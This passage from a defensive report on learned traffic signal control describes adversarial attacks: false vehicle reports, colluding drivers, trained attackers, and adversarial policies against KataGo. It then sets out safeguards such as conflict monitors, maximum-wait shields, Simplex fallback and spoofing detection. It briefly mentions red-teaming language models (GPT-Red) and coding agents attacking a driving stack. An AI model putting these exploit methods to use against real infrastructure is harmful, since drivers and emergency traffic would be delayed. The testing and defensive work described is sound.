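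But actuated control is the fairer comparison. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* found that a learned controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent compared with well-tuned actuated control. If the same were true in Cologne, the average wait at an actuated signal would be between 5.3 ÷ 0.89 = 6.0 seconds and 5.3 ÷ 0.68 = 7.8 seconds. An attack that raised the learned controller's wait to 11.9 seconds would then make it worse than the actuated signal. This comparison is rough because it applies one junction's results to another and treats delay as if it were waiting time. An actuated signal that relied on the same reports would also perform worse when they were false, so a city that is replacing actuated signals should run the attacks on both systems.

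### Attackers that learn by trial

A trained adversary is most useful when the best attack depends on timing or on a sequence of false reports. An earlier attack slowly added false vehicles to one approach of an adaptive signal, but researchers had to find the best rate by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* (Irfan, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) automated this search. Its target was adaptive but not learned, since it gave green time according to how long vehicles had waited.

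At each step, the attack software chose among eleven actions. It could add nothing, add one false vehicle to any of the eight through or left-turn movements, or add one to each of two opposite approaches. It received the number of vehicles on every approach, the current phase and the time left in that phase. It used a very small neural network, with two hidden layers of 24 neurons each, and learned to cause congestion in the simulator.

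The scoring rule for such an attacker needs checking. This one was:

score = total waiting time − 0.2 × number of the action

The researchers wanted the second term to reflect the cost and difficulty of sending false vehicles, but its size depends on the order in which they listed the actions. Sending one false northbound car that turns left is action 10, with a penalty of 2.0 points, while sending two false cars straight ahead from east and west is action 5, with a penalty of 1.0 point. The penalty was probably too small to matter beside waiting times that can add up to hundreds of seconds. A larger penalty could have steered the software away from the worst exploit, so a vendor that reports results from a trained attacker should also publish its scoring rule.

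In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025), a team at Purdue University trained an attacker against a learned controller. The attacker sends reports from one nonexistent automated vehicle. Automated vehicles in this system also report other traffic that their sensors detect, so the false reports can include many other nonexistent vehicles. The attack raised average delay by 62.5 percent in simulation. The researchers presented this as work in progress.

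According to Li, Zhu and Feng's poster, the attacker chooses an approach and the number of false vehicles to add to each stretch of road. Its score rises with total delay and falls with the number of false vehicles. The researchers call it a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't have the controller's weights, but it has all the controller's traffic data. Someone at the roadside would know much less, so the 62.5 percent is better read as an operator's internal test result than as a forecast of what a stranger would achieve.

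The Purdue attack also shows why the limit on invented vehicles depends on the reporting system. If a junction accepts reports of detected traffic, checking identities won't limit how many vehicles an attacker with one identity can claim to have detected. This differs from one authenticated vehicle posing as ten, which Saleh and colleagues don't claim is possible.

### Drivers who lie together

Most of these attackers want to cause delay, but drivers are more likely to want a shorter trip. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco, where learned controllers ran 30 signalised intersections. Thirty of the vehicles colluded, and each could report itself as anything from zero to ten vehicles at each decision.

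The researchers compared simple rules with attackers trained for about 3,000 simulated rush periods, and repeated the comparison with five different groups of 30.

| What the colluding vehicles report | Their average wait (seconds) | Other vehicles' average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| A random number | 3.1 | 34.7 |
| Always five | 4.6 | 34.5 |
| Always ten | 2.0 | 37.6 |
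| A number chosen by a trained attacker | 1.2 | 40.9 |

The simple rule of always claiming to be ten vehicles achieved about 94 percent of the trained attackers' reduction in waiting time. The effect on other vehicles varied a lot. In one of the five groups, the trained attack shortened their average wait from 25.3 to 22.0 seconds.

Training helped attackers much more when the researchers limited how many vehicles each one could claim to be. In one group, honest vehicles waited 14.8 seconds on average. With a limit of two, always claiming two didn't shorten the wait (15.1 seconds), but trained attackers cut it to 10.4. With a limit of three, always claiming three cut the wait to 9.5 seconds, and trained attackers cut it to 6.1. The trained vehicles could share information and hold back when another member of the group needed the green, which vehicles that always claim the maximum can't do.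 An operator who tightens the limits on an input and finds that the simple rules no longer work should therefore still test with a trained attacker before considering the problem solved.

Qu and colleagues also report that the gain shrinks as more vehicles collude. Their detailed results, which come from one group and its subsets, support this only in part:

| Colluding vehicles | Average wait if honest (seconds) | Average wait when colluding (seconds) | Trip time saved per vehicle (seconds) |
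|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 13.1 |
| 30 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 13.9 |

The saving per vehicle fell from 19.0 to 13.9 seconds, but the vehicles that joined later had less waiting to avoid. Five colluding vehicles avoided 95 percent of their waiting time and thirty avoided 94 percent, so there is little sign that they interfered with each other.

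The benefit would have to disappear as more vehicles used the trick. If all 493 vehicles each claimed to be ten vehicles, the proportions between the roads would be the same as if everyone had told the truth. But thirty vehicles are only 6 percent of the traffic, too few to show where the benefit ends. An operator shouldn't count on overuse to stop a trick that a few dozen commuters share.

The researchers recommend updating the controller often, because attackers need time to learn how to exploit it. They estimate that 1,000 training periods could take at least a year in real life. That estimate is plausible for people who learn only on the street, since it amounts to about three trips a day. Frequent updates give little protection against someone who trains in a simulator, and none against someone who simply claims to be ten vehicles every time.

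### Strong average performance and hidden weaknesses

A controller that handles ordinary traffic extremely well may still be easy to fool. The most thorough evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It can search ahead before each move, and how well it plays depends on the number of positions it examines, known as visits.

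The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program on games against it. The attacker could see which move KataGo's neural network would choose in any position but could not read the network's weights. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

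The researchers then added a hard rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test. So they trained another attacker against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then encircles and captures the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

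This cyclic attack won 97.3 percent of games against the unprotected KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. Even at ten million visits, when a move can take more than an hour on good home hardware, the attack won 72 percent of 50 games. The attacking program is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

People can also use the trick without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 percent of games on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to repeat. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account of the follow-up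 research, reports that amateurs have used it to beat Go programs.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before the team trained software to look for one. So several years of public use without a known exploit would be weak evidence that a learned signal controller cannot be exploited.

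KataGo played well on average but still had this gap because training concentrates on common situations. A comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* suggests that these rings came up too rarely in KataGo's games against itself for it to learn to handle them. A signal controller trained on normal traffic could have similar gaps, for example when three approaches are empty and the fourth has a full turning lane.

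Wind farm control is a closer comparison with infrastructure. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tested controllers that turn turbines slightly to disturb the wind less for those behind them. An established controller, based on the PyWake wind-farm model, did very well with accurate sensors. But against four of the trained attackers, which falsified the sensor readings, the farm produced little more power than it would have without turning the turbines.

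### Retraining on known exploits

The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers include attacks in the training data so that the controller learns to handle them. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a widely used defence that also improves resistance to unknown attacks. The Go experiments are much stronger evidence that it helps against known attacks than that it helps against unknown ones.

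KataGo's developers began this kind of training in December 2022, starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation on the same trick.

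*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after more than twice as much training, along with two others. One of those two alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of neural network that Go programs normally use with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board at once. The table shows how each defence did against earlier attacks and against a new attacker. The defending program used 65,536 visits against the new attacker.

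| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked positions | Never lost to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Usually beat all earlier attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, at 512 visits | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic trick. A human can easily learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo did not generalize from the examples. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the number of different ring positions is enormous, and that an attacker has little reason to look for another once it finds one that works. The researchers also found an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.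 This attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

Retraining did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical. Nobody has shown this yet, and the attackers in the nine-round experiment needed at most about a quarter of the computing that had gone into the program they beat.

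The same experiment shows how a weak attacker can make a controller look safe. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did poorly against KataGo. The final attacker later beat all three versions, even with deep search, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A single failed attack is poor evidence that a controller is safe, so a tester should train several attackers from different starting points.

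The same pattern appears in other systems. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but a new attacker, trained from scratch, found a different weak point. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains attackers and language models against each other on a large scale. The attacker finds a strategy, the models learn to resist it, and the attacker moves on to another. An attacker facing many different models looked for the particular weakness of each one instead of relying on a single trick. A signal vendor could do the same by training its attacker against several versions of the controller.

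*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports the experiment closest to a road setting. AI coding agents attacked and defended Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a clear 60-metre route in a simulator. Over eight rounds, new attacks beat earlier defences, the defenders partly recovered, and some failures persisted. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers began to target the new defence itself. The researchers ran the driving experiment only once, with 40-minute sessions for each agent, so it shows that this pattern can occur but not how often.

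### How far a board game carries over to a road

The Go results are good evidence that a system can perform superbly on average and still have a weakness that anyone can learn to use. They are much weaker evidence of how often a stranger would find such a weakness in a traffic signal. The Go attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and controlled half the moves in every game, and a person at a junction can't do either. The original cyclic attacker also won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of its games against two other strong Go programs it had never trained on. An attacker trained on an imitation of a signal controller might likewise do much worse against the real one, although people who understood the cyclic trick adapted it to other Go programs much more successfully.

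A signal controller is also far simpler than a Go program. The Cologne controller reads 16 numbers and chooses among eight phases, so a tester can cover a much larger share of its possible situations than in Go. A mistake that loses a game of Go can't be undone, while a badly chosen phase delays some drivers by a few seconds or minutes, provided that other safeguards work.

A traffic signal is harder to defend than a Go program in two respects, though. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because a player gives up nothing by resisting attacks. A signal can't learn to ignore sudden demand, because it has to respond to real queues. KataGo also always has accurate information about the board, so its mistakes are errors of judgement, which more training can in principle correct. In the false-report attack, the controller may be making a good decision based on reports of traffic that doesn't exist.

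That difference limits what retraining can do. If ten real cars and ten invented ones produce the same 16 numbers, the controller has to treat them alike however much training it gets, so it can resist the false queue only by serving the real one less well. In the Cologne experiment, the attacker raised the queue lengths but not the waiting times, so retraining might teach a controller to distrust a long queue whose first vehicle has only just arrived. The attacker could then falsify the waiting time too. To tell a perfect imitation from real traffic, the controller needs information from a source the attacker doesn't control. *MDRC*, by Li and colleagues, leaves the controller unchanged and instead repairs suspicious data before it gets there.

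Attacking and defending a signal controller both take less computing than they do in Go. The cyclic attack took about 2,200 days of computing on a high-end graphics processor, or 14 percent of what KataGo's training had used. The Cologne controller is a small network trained on 100,000 decisions, which an ordinary computer can probably manage in hours. It would be practical for an attacker to use a hundred times as much computing as the vendor did, but the vendor could also train hundreds of attackers. That was impractical in Go, where finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. Testing this idea on a small signal controller would take much less computing, but no published study appears to have done so.

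Until someone does, a vendor should treat retraining as a repair that needs a fresh test. It should keep every known exploit as a permanent check and confirm that the new version still handles honest traffic well. It should then train several new attackers against that version, since the old ones will almost certainly fail. The report to the buyer should give the number of attackers, the simulated hours each one trained, what each could observe and alter, and the worst result any of them achieved. A buyer can check a claim such as "Ten attackers, each trained for 1,000 simulated hours, raised the average wait by at most four seconds" and compare it with another vendor's, but can't do that with "Robust to adversarial attack."

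## Limit what the controller can do whatever it is told

Testing and retraining can remove known exploits, but they can't show that none are left, so an operator needs limits that hold even when somebody has fooled the controller. Traffic signals already have one that stops crossing roads from getting a green light at the same time. That limit doesn't prevent delays, so the operator has to add others.

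### What the conflict monitor prevents

A conflict monitor is an interlock, a simple independent mechanism that blocks dangerous outputs whatever the AI controller asks for. It sits in the signal cabinet and works like this:

1. The controller chooses a phase and switches on the circuits for its lights.
2. The monitor measures the voltage on the circuits, so it checks the lights that are actually on, not the ones the controller requested.
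3. It compares them with a table of combinations that engineers have permitted at that intersection.
4. If it finds a forbidden combination, it takes the lights away from the controller and makes them flash.

The U.S. Access Board explains that newer cabinets instead have a malfunction management unit, which also exchanges data with the controller. Washington State's transportation department (WSDOT, 2024) uses the two names as synonyms in its test method.

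Some monitors check for more than conflicts. The City of Toronto's *Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) has technicians confirm that the monitor reacts to a missing red light. If the monitor has the extra features, they also test whether it detects a green and a yellow lit together for the same phase, or a clearance time that is too short. A buyer should ask which of these checks the cabinet's monitor performs.

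Flashing mode is safe but slow. The Texas transportation department's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red in every direction after a malfunction, so every driver has to stop and take turns. Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) also allows flashing yellow on the main road, and requires a separate flasher that keeps working even if someone removes both the controller and the monitor.

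If an AI controller could request a forbidden combination of lights, anyone who found an input that triggered this request could put the whole junction into flashing mode. The AI should therefore choose from a list of permitted phases and have no control over individual lights.

It should not control clearance times either. Under California's rules for steady operation, a yellow should last between 3 and 6 seconds, and its length may not vary from one cycle to the next within a timing plan (Caltrans, 2026). The all-red period may lengthen if a detector predicts that a driver will run the light, but it may not shorten.

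The ordinary signal controller, which usually stays in the cabinet when a city adds AI, can enforce these times along with the minimum and maximum green. But other equipment may be able to switch the limits off. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, an older US reference work, lists external commands that disable the maximum green and omit the all-red period. It also warns that some systems check downloaded timings against local limits, while others overwrite the old values without checking. The buyer should have the vendor show that the AI software, and any cloud service behind it, can't switch off the limits or overwrite them unchecked.

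### What the monitor leaves open

The monitor's table lists combinations of lights but has no information about traffic. If an empty road has a green light for ten minutes, that passes the check, even if an ambulance is stuck in the queue on the other road.

Rapid switching also passes, as long as each green lasts its minimum time. With 6 seconds of clearance after every green, a controller that always uses 40-second greens shows green for 40 ÷ 46, or 87 percent, of the time. If someone tricks it into switching after a 7-second minimum, the share falls to 7 ÷ 13, or 54 percent. Raising the minimum to 15 seconds would keep the share at 71 percent or more.

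False emergency requests are a more serious gap. Under the California rules, an emergency vehicle's request can't shorten the yellow or the all-red period, but it ends any walk signal immediately and may shorten or cancel the time pedestrians have to finish crossing. A false request could therefore leave someone in the road when traffic gets a green light, and the monitor would not react because the lights would be in a permitted combination. The rules don't allow a bus's request to shorten pedestrians' time to finish crossing.

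The rules also require the system to prevent two emergency vehicles on different approaches from taking over the signal at once. Depending on how the equipment handles competing requests, a false request that arrives first could delay a real ambulance.

### Put a limit on the longest red

An operator can work out the longest possible red without knowing anything about the attacker. Suppose a junction serves four phases in a fixed order, with a maximum green of 40 seconds and 6 seconds of clearance after each green. When a phase loses its green, its own clearance comes first, then the other three phases each take up to 46 seconds:

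longest red = 6 + 3 × (40 + 6) = 144 seconds

No false report can make the red longer than that, because the calculation uses only the fixed order and the time limits.

The first driver in the queue can't wait longer than 144 seconds, but drivers further back can. Suppose an attacker makes the controller give the other three phases their maximum green and this one its minimum of 7 seconds. At roughly 2 seconds per car, about three cars per lane get through on each green. The cycle lasts 7 + 6 + 138 = 151 seconds, so the tenth car waits for the fourth green, which starts after 144 + 3 × 151 = 597 seconds, or almost ten minutes. If more than about 70 cars an hour arrive in that lane, the queue keeps growing until the attack stops. Guaranteeing 20 seconds of green whenever there is a queue would let the tenth car through on the first green.

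A controller that can pick any phase every ten seconds, like the simulated one in Cologne, has no maximum red time. It can skip a phase for as long as its inputs favor the others. This can happen without an attacker. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) warns that a controller rewarded for short queues can make some vehicles wait intolerably long, because the reward doesn't depend on how long each one has been waiting.

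A maximum-wait rule fixes this. The software times each phase from when it loses its green. At every decision, if a phase has reached the limit, it gets the next green, whatever the AI selects. Only one phase can lose its green at a time, so no two phases reach the limit together and one forced green never delays another.

The table applies the rule to a controller with eight phases, 10-second decisions and 3 seconds of yellow at each change. The last column assumes that an attacker has tricked the AI into always asking for the same phase.

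| Maximum-wait limit | Longest red | Share of time the attacker's phase gets |
|---|---|---|
| 70 seconds | 73 seconds | 13% |
| 120 seconds | 123 seconds | 46% |
| 240 seconds | 243 seconds | 72% |
| None | Unlimited | 100% |

With a limit of 70 seconds, the rule forces the eight phases into a fixed rotation and leaves the AI no choices. The limit can't be any lower, because the other seven phases need 70 seconds in total.

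The rule wastes time if it serves phases nobody is using. With a 120-second limit, each unneeded phase takes 10 seconds out of every 130, or about 8 percent. The operator could skip phases with no detected traffic, but then anyone who could hide traffic from the detectors could defeat the rule. A reasonable compromise is to skip such a phase a few times and then serve it anyway.

### Train the limits in, or enforce them from outside

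Some researchers train the controller to respect limits. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (Satheesh and Powell, 2025) requires that no light stay green too long and that no phase or individual light miss too many turns in a row. During training, the software subtracts a penalty for violations from the controller's score and increases the penalty while violations stay above a target.

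The researchers tested their method on simulated networks in Hangzhou, Jinan and New York, with 12 to 48 intersections each. It scored 10 to 13 percent better on average than three other training methods under the same limits. It usually broke the limits less often than they did, but it still broke them sometimes, and the researchers leave hard limits to future work. An attacker can also create traffic patterns that were rare in training, and learned good behaviour is least reliable in those conditions.

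A limit on missed turns is also not enough without a maximum green time, because a green that never ends doesn't cause anyone to miss more turns. Under the paper's way of counting, a light allowed to miss ten turns could wait through eleven other phases. At 46 seconds each, plus the first clearance, the wait would be 512 seconds.

A limit enforced from outside the AI does not depend on the AI's training. A shield is a small program that sits between the AI and the signal and either passes on each command or replaces it. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, trace the idea to *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem and colleagues, 2015), which proposed generating shields automatically from a formal statement of the rules, so that each shield is correct by construction and interferes as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and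 colleagues, 2018) applied shields to learned controllers. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) describes a related method, which constrains the AI with a formal diagram of states and permitted steps, and tests it on signal control.

The maximum-wait rule is one of the simplest useful shields for a signal. It needs only clocks and the current phase, so false traffic data can't affect it.

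Pranger and colleagues built a shield that compares the queues in the two directions and overrides the controller when the penalty for the imbalance exceeds the penalty for interfering. In one simulation, traffic shifted until 65 percent of arriving cars were on one road, while the controller kept giving each direction 20 seconds. The shield cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude. It did the same across six junctions in a model of Helsinki after the researchers blocked part of a highway. The controllers in these tests couldn't adapt, so large gains were fairly easy to get, and the team left tests on deep-learning controllers for later.

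This kind of shield can also be attacked, because it keeps updating its model of traffic from the queues it observes. With the team's setting of 0.3, the latest observation of a given situation eventually carries about 70 percent of the weight in the shield's estimate, so a few false queues could mislead it. A setting of 0.9 would make the estimate change more slowly and cut that weight to 10 percent. The researchers saw only minor differences in waiting time when they varied this setting, so the slower one may add little delay. An operator who wants a guarantee should still enforce the hard limits with a shield that doesn't use traffic data, and treat a queue-based one as an optional improvement.

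### Hand over to a simpler controller

The Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), replaces the whole controller instead of single commands. A complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, well-verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller can't recover it. At a traffic signal, the simple controller could be a fixed plan or ordinary actuated control. The institute behind the Bremerhaven project planned something similar, with a separate safety controller alongside its learned one.

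The difficult part is handing over while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose it can clear 12 cars a minute from an approach where 9 arrive. The queue then shrinks by 3 cars a minute, so a queue of 60 takes 20 minutes to clear. If the road has room for only 40 cars before the queue blocks the previous junction, a handover at 60 comes too late. The operator should do this calculation for the busiest hour, when the simple controller has the least spare capacity.

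The simple controller also has to work well enough to be worth switching to. In the Cologne simulation, switching to the fixed plan would have done more harm than the constant false reports did. A well-tuned actuated controller is probably a better choice, as long as it doesn't rely on the same false reports.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, advises operators of physical systems to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their safety procedures. It leaves each operator to choose the thresholds, which depend on how well the operator can detect probing.

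### How much authority to give the AI

The same guidance distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which influences control directly. CISA urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Traffic signals also have a middle option, in which the AI adjusts a plan set by engineers.

For the four-phase junction above, suppose the fixed plan gives each phase 25 seconds of green. The normal red is then 6 + 3 × 31 = 99 seconds. Suppose also that the AI can add up to 15 seconds to each green, as the system in Beijing's Haidian district can at congested junctions. It can then lengthen a red by at most 45 seconds, to 144 seconds, whatever anyone does to its inputs.

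| What the AI may do | Longest red at this junction | When a prober sees an effect | What the city gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest plans to engineers | 99 seconds | Weeks later, if at all | Any response to traffic in the moment |
| Add up to 15 seconds to each green | 144 seconds | Within a cycle or two | Skipping empty phases or changing their order |
| Pick any phase | Unlimited without a maximum-wait rule | Within about ten seconds | Nothing, until the operator adds limits |

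Giving the controller less authority also makes each trial less informative. With the same noise as in the earlier estimates, a prober needs about 28 trials with a trick and 28 without it to confirm that it saves 15 seconds, compared with four of each for a trick that saves 40. A prober who times the greens directly would need fewer trials, but still couldn't find an effect larger than the limit allows.

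No published study appears to compare all three levels at the same junction, so it is hard to say how much efficiency a city loses at each. The results for *Traffic-R1*'s expert-approved plans and for learned control in simulation are measured against different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show how much efficiency is lost by requiring human approval.

Human approval isn't a complete safeguard either. An engineer who has approved hundreds of good plans may stop reading them closely, and the CISA guidance warns that operators who rely on AI can miss what the AI misses. The engineer should see the largest change from the current plan and the longest red light the new plan allows, because those two numbers make an unusual plan quick to spot.

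For a first installation, adjusting within a plan is probably the best choice. It still responds to traffic, and an engineer can calculate its worst case by hand.

### Cap the influence of any one source

A limit on how long a light can stay red applies no matter how many people are attacking. Within that limit, capping the influence of each data source restricts what one person can do. Chen and colleagues were surprised that I-SIG let data from a single vehicle change the plan for an intersection that typically has more than 100 vehicles in it.

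Caltrans already says that buses should not normally get priority more than once every other signal cycle. If a request adds 10 seconds of green and the cycle lasts 90 seconds, this limits someone imitating buses to 10 extra seconds in every 180, or 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent without the limit. The same rules give no such figure for emergency vehicles, presumably because several fire engines may need to pass in quick succession. They recommend that emergency transmitters be able to send an identity, which would let an operator cap the requests from each vehicle.

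The easiest limit to place on an AI controller is a cap on its input. For example, the software could count at most five cars based on one vehicle's report, even if its method of estimating queues suggests 45.

A cap can also apply to the decision:

1. The software calculates the green time using all the data.
2. It repeats the calculation with one source's reports replaced by the usual traffic for that hour.
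3. If the results differ by more than the cap, it moves the green only as far as the cap allows.

If the green would last 38 seconds with the source and 20 without it, letting the source change it by at most 5 seconds gives 25 seconds. A controller that picks phases needs a different limit, because it can't switch partway between two phases. The operator could let each source change at most one decision in twelve. At 360 decisions an hour, someone who could otherwise change all of them could then change only 30. No published study appears to have tested this on a learned signal controller, so an operator would have to rerun the simulated attacks to see how much harm those 30 changes could do.

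A cap on each account or vehicle fails if one person can create many accounts or vehicles. One of the Dutch cycling platforms treated every new connection as a new cyclist, so a cap per cyclist would have changed little. The operator should also cap the whole channel, for example by letting all app reports together extend the cyclists' green by at most 10 seconds per cycle. This would sometimes delay a real crowd of cyclists, but they could still use the button or the detectors.

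### Whether tight limits cancel the benefit of AI

A vendor may object that every limit takes away some of the flexibility a city buys AI for. This can be true. With the 70-second limit in the earlier table, the controller is just an expensive way to run a fixed rotation. Satheesh and Powell also suspect that their limits on missed turns made the controller choose unhelpful phases too often. Under those limits, their method's lead over the others shrank from about 13 percent to between 11 and 12 percent. That is only indirect evidence that limits hurt performance, because the competing methods faced the same limits and the researchers did not test a controller without any.

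Other evidence suggests that moderate limits can do little harm to overall traffic flow. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) added a penalty for uneven queues and cut the longest waits by up to 63 percent without losing overall efficiency. A method without the penalty had left some vehicles waiting between 270 and 437 seconds. However, the study controlled robot vehicles instead of traffic lights, and a penalty is softer than a hard limit. When Pranger and colleagues used a shield to favour buses, other traffic waited longer.

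None of these studies measures how much worse a learned signal controller performs under a hard maximum-wait rule. A vendor can find out by simulating the same traffic with and without the rule, first without attacks and then under the worst attacks found so far. It should also try training the controller with the rule in place, since a controller trained without it may respond badly when its choices are overridden.

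The buyer can then compare the two effects. Suppose the rule raises the average wait on honest days from 20 to 21 seconds, and cuts it under attack from 60 to 30. If f is the share of time under attack, the rule breaks even when:

(1 − f) × 1 = f × 30, so f = 1 ÷ 31, or about 3 percent

If attacks are rarer than that, the rule slightly lengthens the average wait. A city may still want it, because the average can be low even when traffic on one approach, including an ambulance, waits ten minutes.

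## Check the inputs and recover from bad ones

Limits on the controller cap the damage from false data, but an attacker can still make people wait longer within those limits. An operator can reduce that harm by checking inputs before the controller acts on them and deciding in advance what the controller should use instead when a check fails.

### What a certificate proves

Connected vehicles sign their messages with a secret key, and the roadside unit checks each signature using the vehicle's certificate from an issuing authority. A valid signature shows that the message came from a device with that key and wasn't changed on the way, but not that the message is true. The vehicle's own equipment supplies the position and speed, so a person who controls that equipment can make it sign a false position.

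Shen, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, assume the same attacker as the I-SIG study, someone who tampers with the radio unit in their own car and sends false positions under its real certificate. *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control* also considers attackers who take over someone else's vehicle physically, by radio or with malware.

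Certificates are still useful, because an operator can trace repeated false reports to one certificate and have the authority revoke it. They can also limit Sybil attacks, which Płaczek and Bernas (2017) studied in *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control*. In these attacks, one sender poses as many vehicles. If every vehicle needs its own certificate, the sender needs ten certificates to pose as ten cars.

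This limit fails if the junction accepts a single report covering many vehicles, such as the total for an approach, which Saleh and colleagues consider. A buyer should ask whether the junction checks each vehicle's message or only the total.

### Compare each claim with what the lane can carry

Suppose the controller receives reports of 20 new vehicles in one lane within 10 seconds, on a road with a speed limit of 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). A standard model of how drivers follow each other, which Shen and colleagues also use, gives the shortest normal time between cars:

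time between cars = reaction time + (spacing when stopped ÷ speed)

Reaction times in this model are typically 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, and the spacing when stopped is 6.0 to 9.6 metres. With middle values and a speed of 13.9 metres per second, the time between cars is 1.35 + 7.8 ÷ 13.9 = 1.91 seconds, so about five cars can arrive in 10 seconds. With the lowest values it is 1.43 seconds, so seven can arrive. At least 13 of the 20 reports must therefore be wrong.

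The operator should set the limit at seven, because a limit of five would reject some real groups of closely spaced cars. Even then, equipment that no one has tampered with will sometimes fail the check. For example, a roadside radio may report every vehicle in range at once after it restarts.

Saleh and colleagues suggest limiting queue growth as a simple first filter, but they have not tested it. On its own, such a limit would do little against their attack. If no real cars arrive, an attacker can add seven fake vehicles per lane in the first ten seconds and three in the next ten. The limit would therefore delay the attack by only one decision in reaching the ten vehicles per lane that did so much harm in Cologne.

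A false queue is harder to maintain if the operator also checks how it shrinks. A 7-second green lets only about three cars leave each lane. If the reports still show ten waiting cars after several greens, and the loop at the stop line has counted none leaving, the queue is probably false. A broken-down car would produce the same data, so the operator should check a camera before blaming an attacker.

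With a second loop at the far end of the lane, the operator can put a direct limit on the queue:

vehicles in the lane = vehicles counted in − vehicles counted out

The reported queue can't be longer than the number of cars in the lane, but errors in counting those cars build up. If the entry loop misses 2 percent of cars, the count will be ten too low after 500 cars, and the check will start to reject real queues. The software should reset the count whenever a camera shows that the lane is empty.

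### Compare the reports with a camera

A traffic camera can show directly whether a reported car exists, but Shen and colleagues assume a camera range of only 91 metres, while vehicle radios typically reach more than 300. The I-SIG attacks usually placed the false vehicle near the far end of the approach, out of the camera's view. The detector that the team built handles this in three steps:

1. It compares reports from vehicles near the junction with the camera's measurements.
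2. It works outwards from these vehicles, using the car-following model to estimate where the next one should be. The further a report is from the estimate, the more suspicious it is. To allow for cars without radios, the detector waits until they enter the camera's view and then works out where they were earlier.
3. It takes the five most suspicious vehicles and recalculates the signal plan without each of them in turn. If leaving one out would reduce total delay by more than a set percentage, it flags that vehicle.

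The third step is needed because honest drivers who change lanes also deviate from the model. The false vehicle was always among the five most suspicious, but it ranked first in only 89 to 93 percent of cases.

The researchers tested the detector in a simulator against the false arrivals and false queues from the I-SIG study. The table shows the share of attacked signal plans the detector caught at four false-alarm rates.

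| Vehicles with radios | Attack | 7% false alarms | 5% | 3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | False arrival | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
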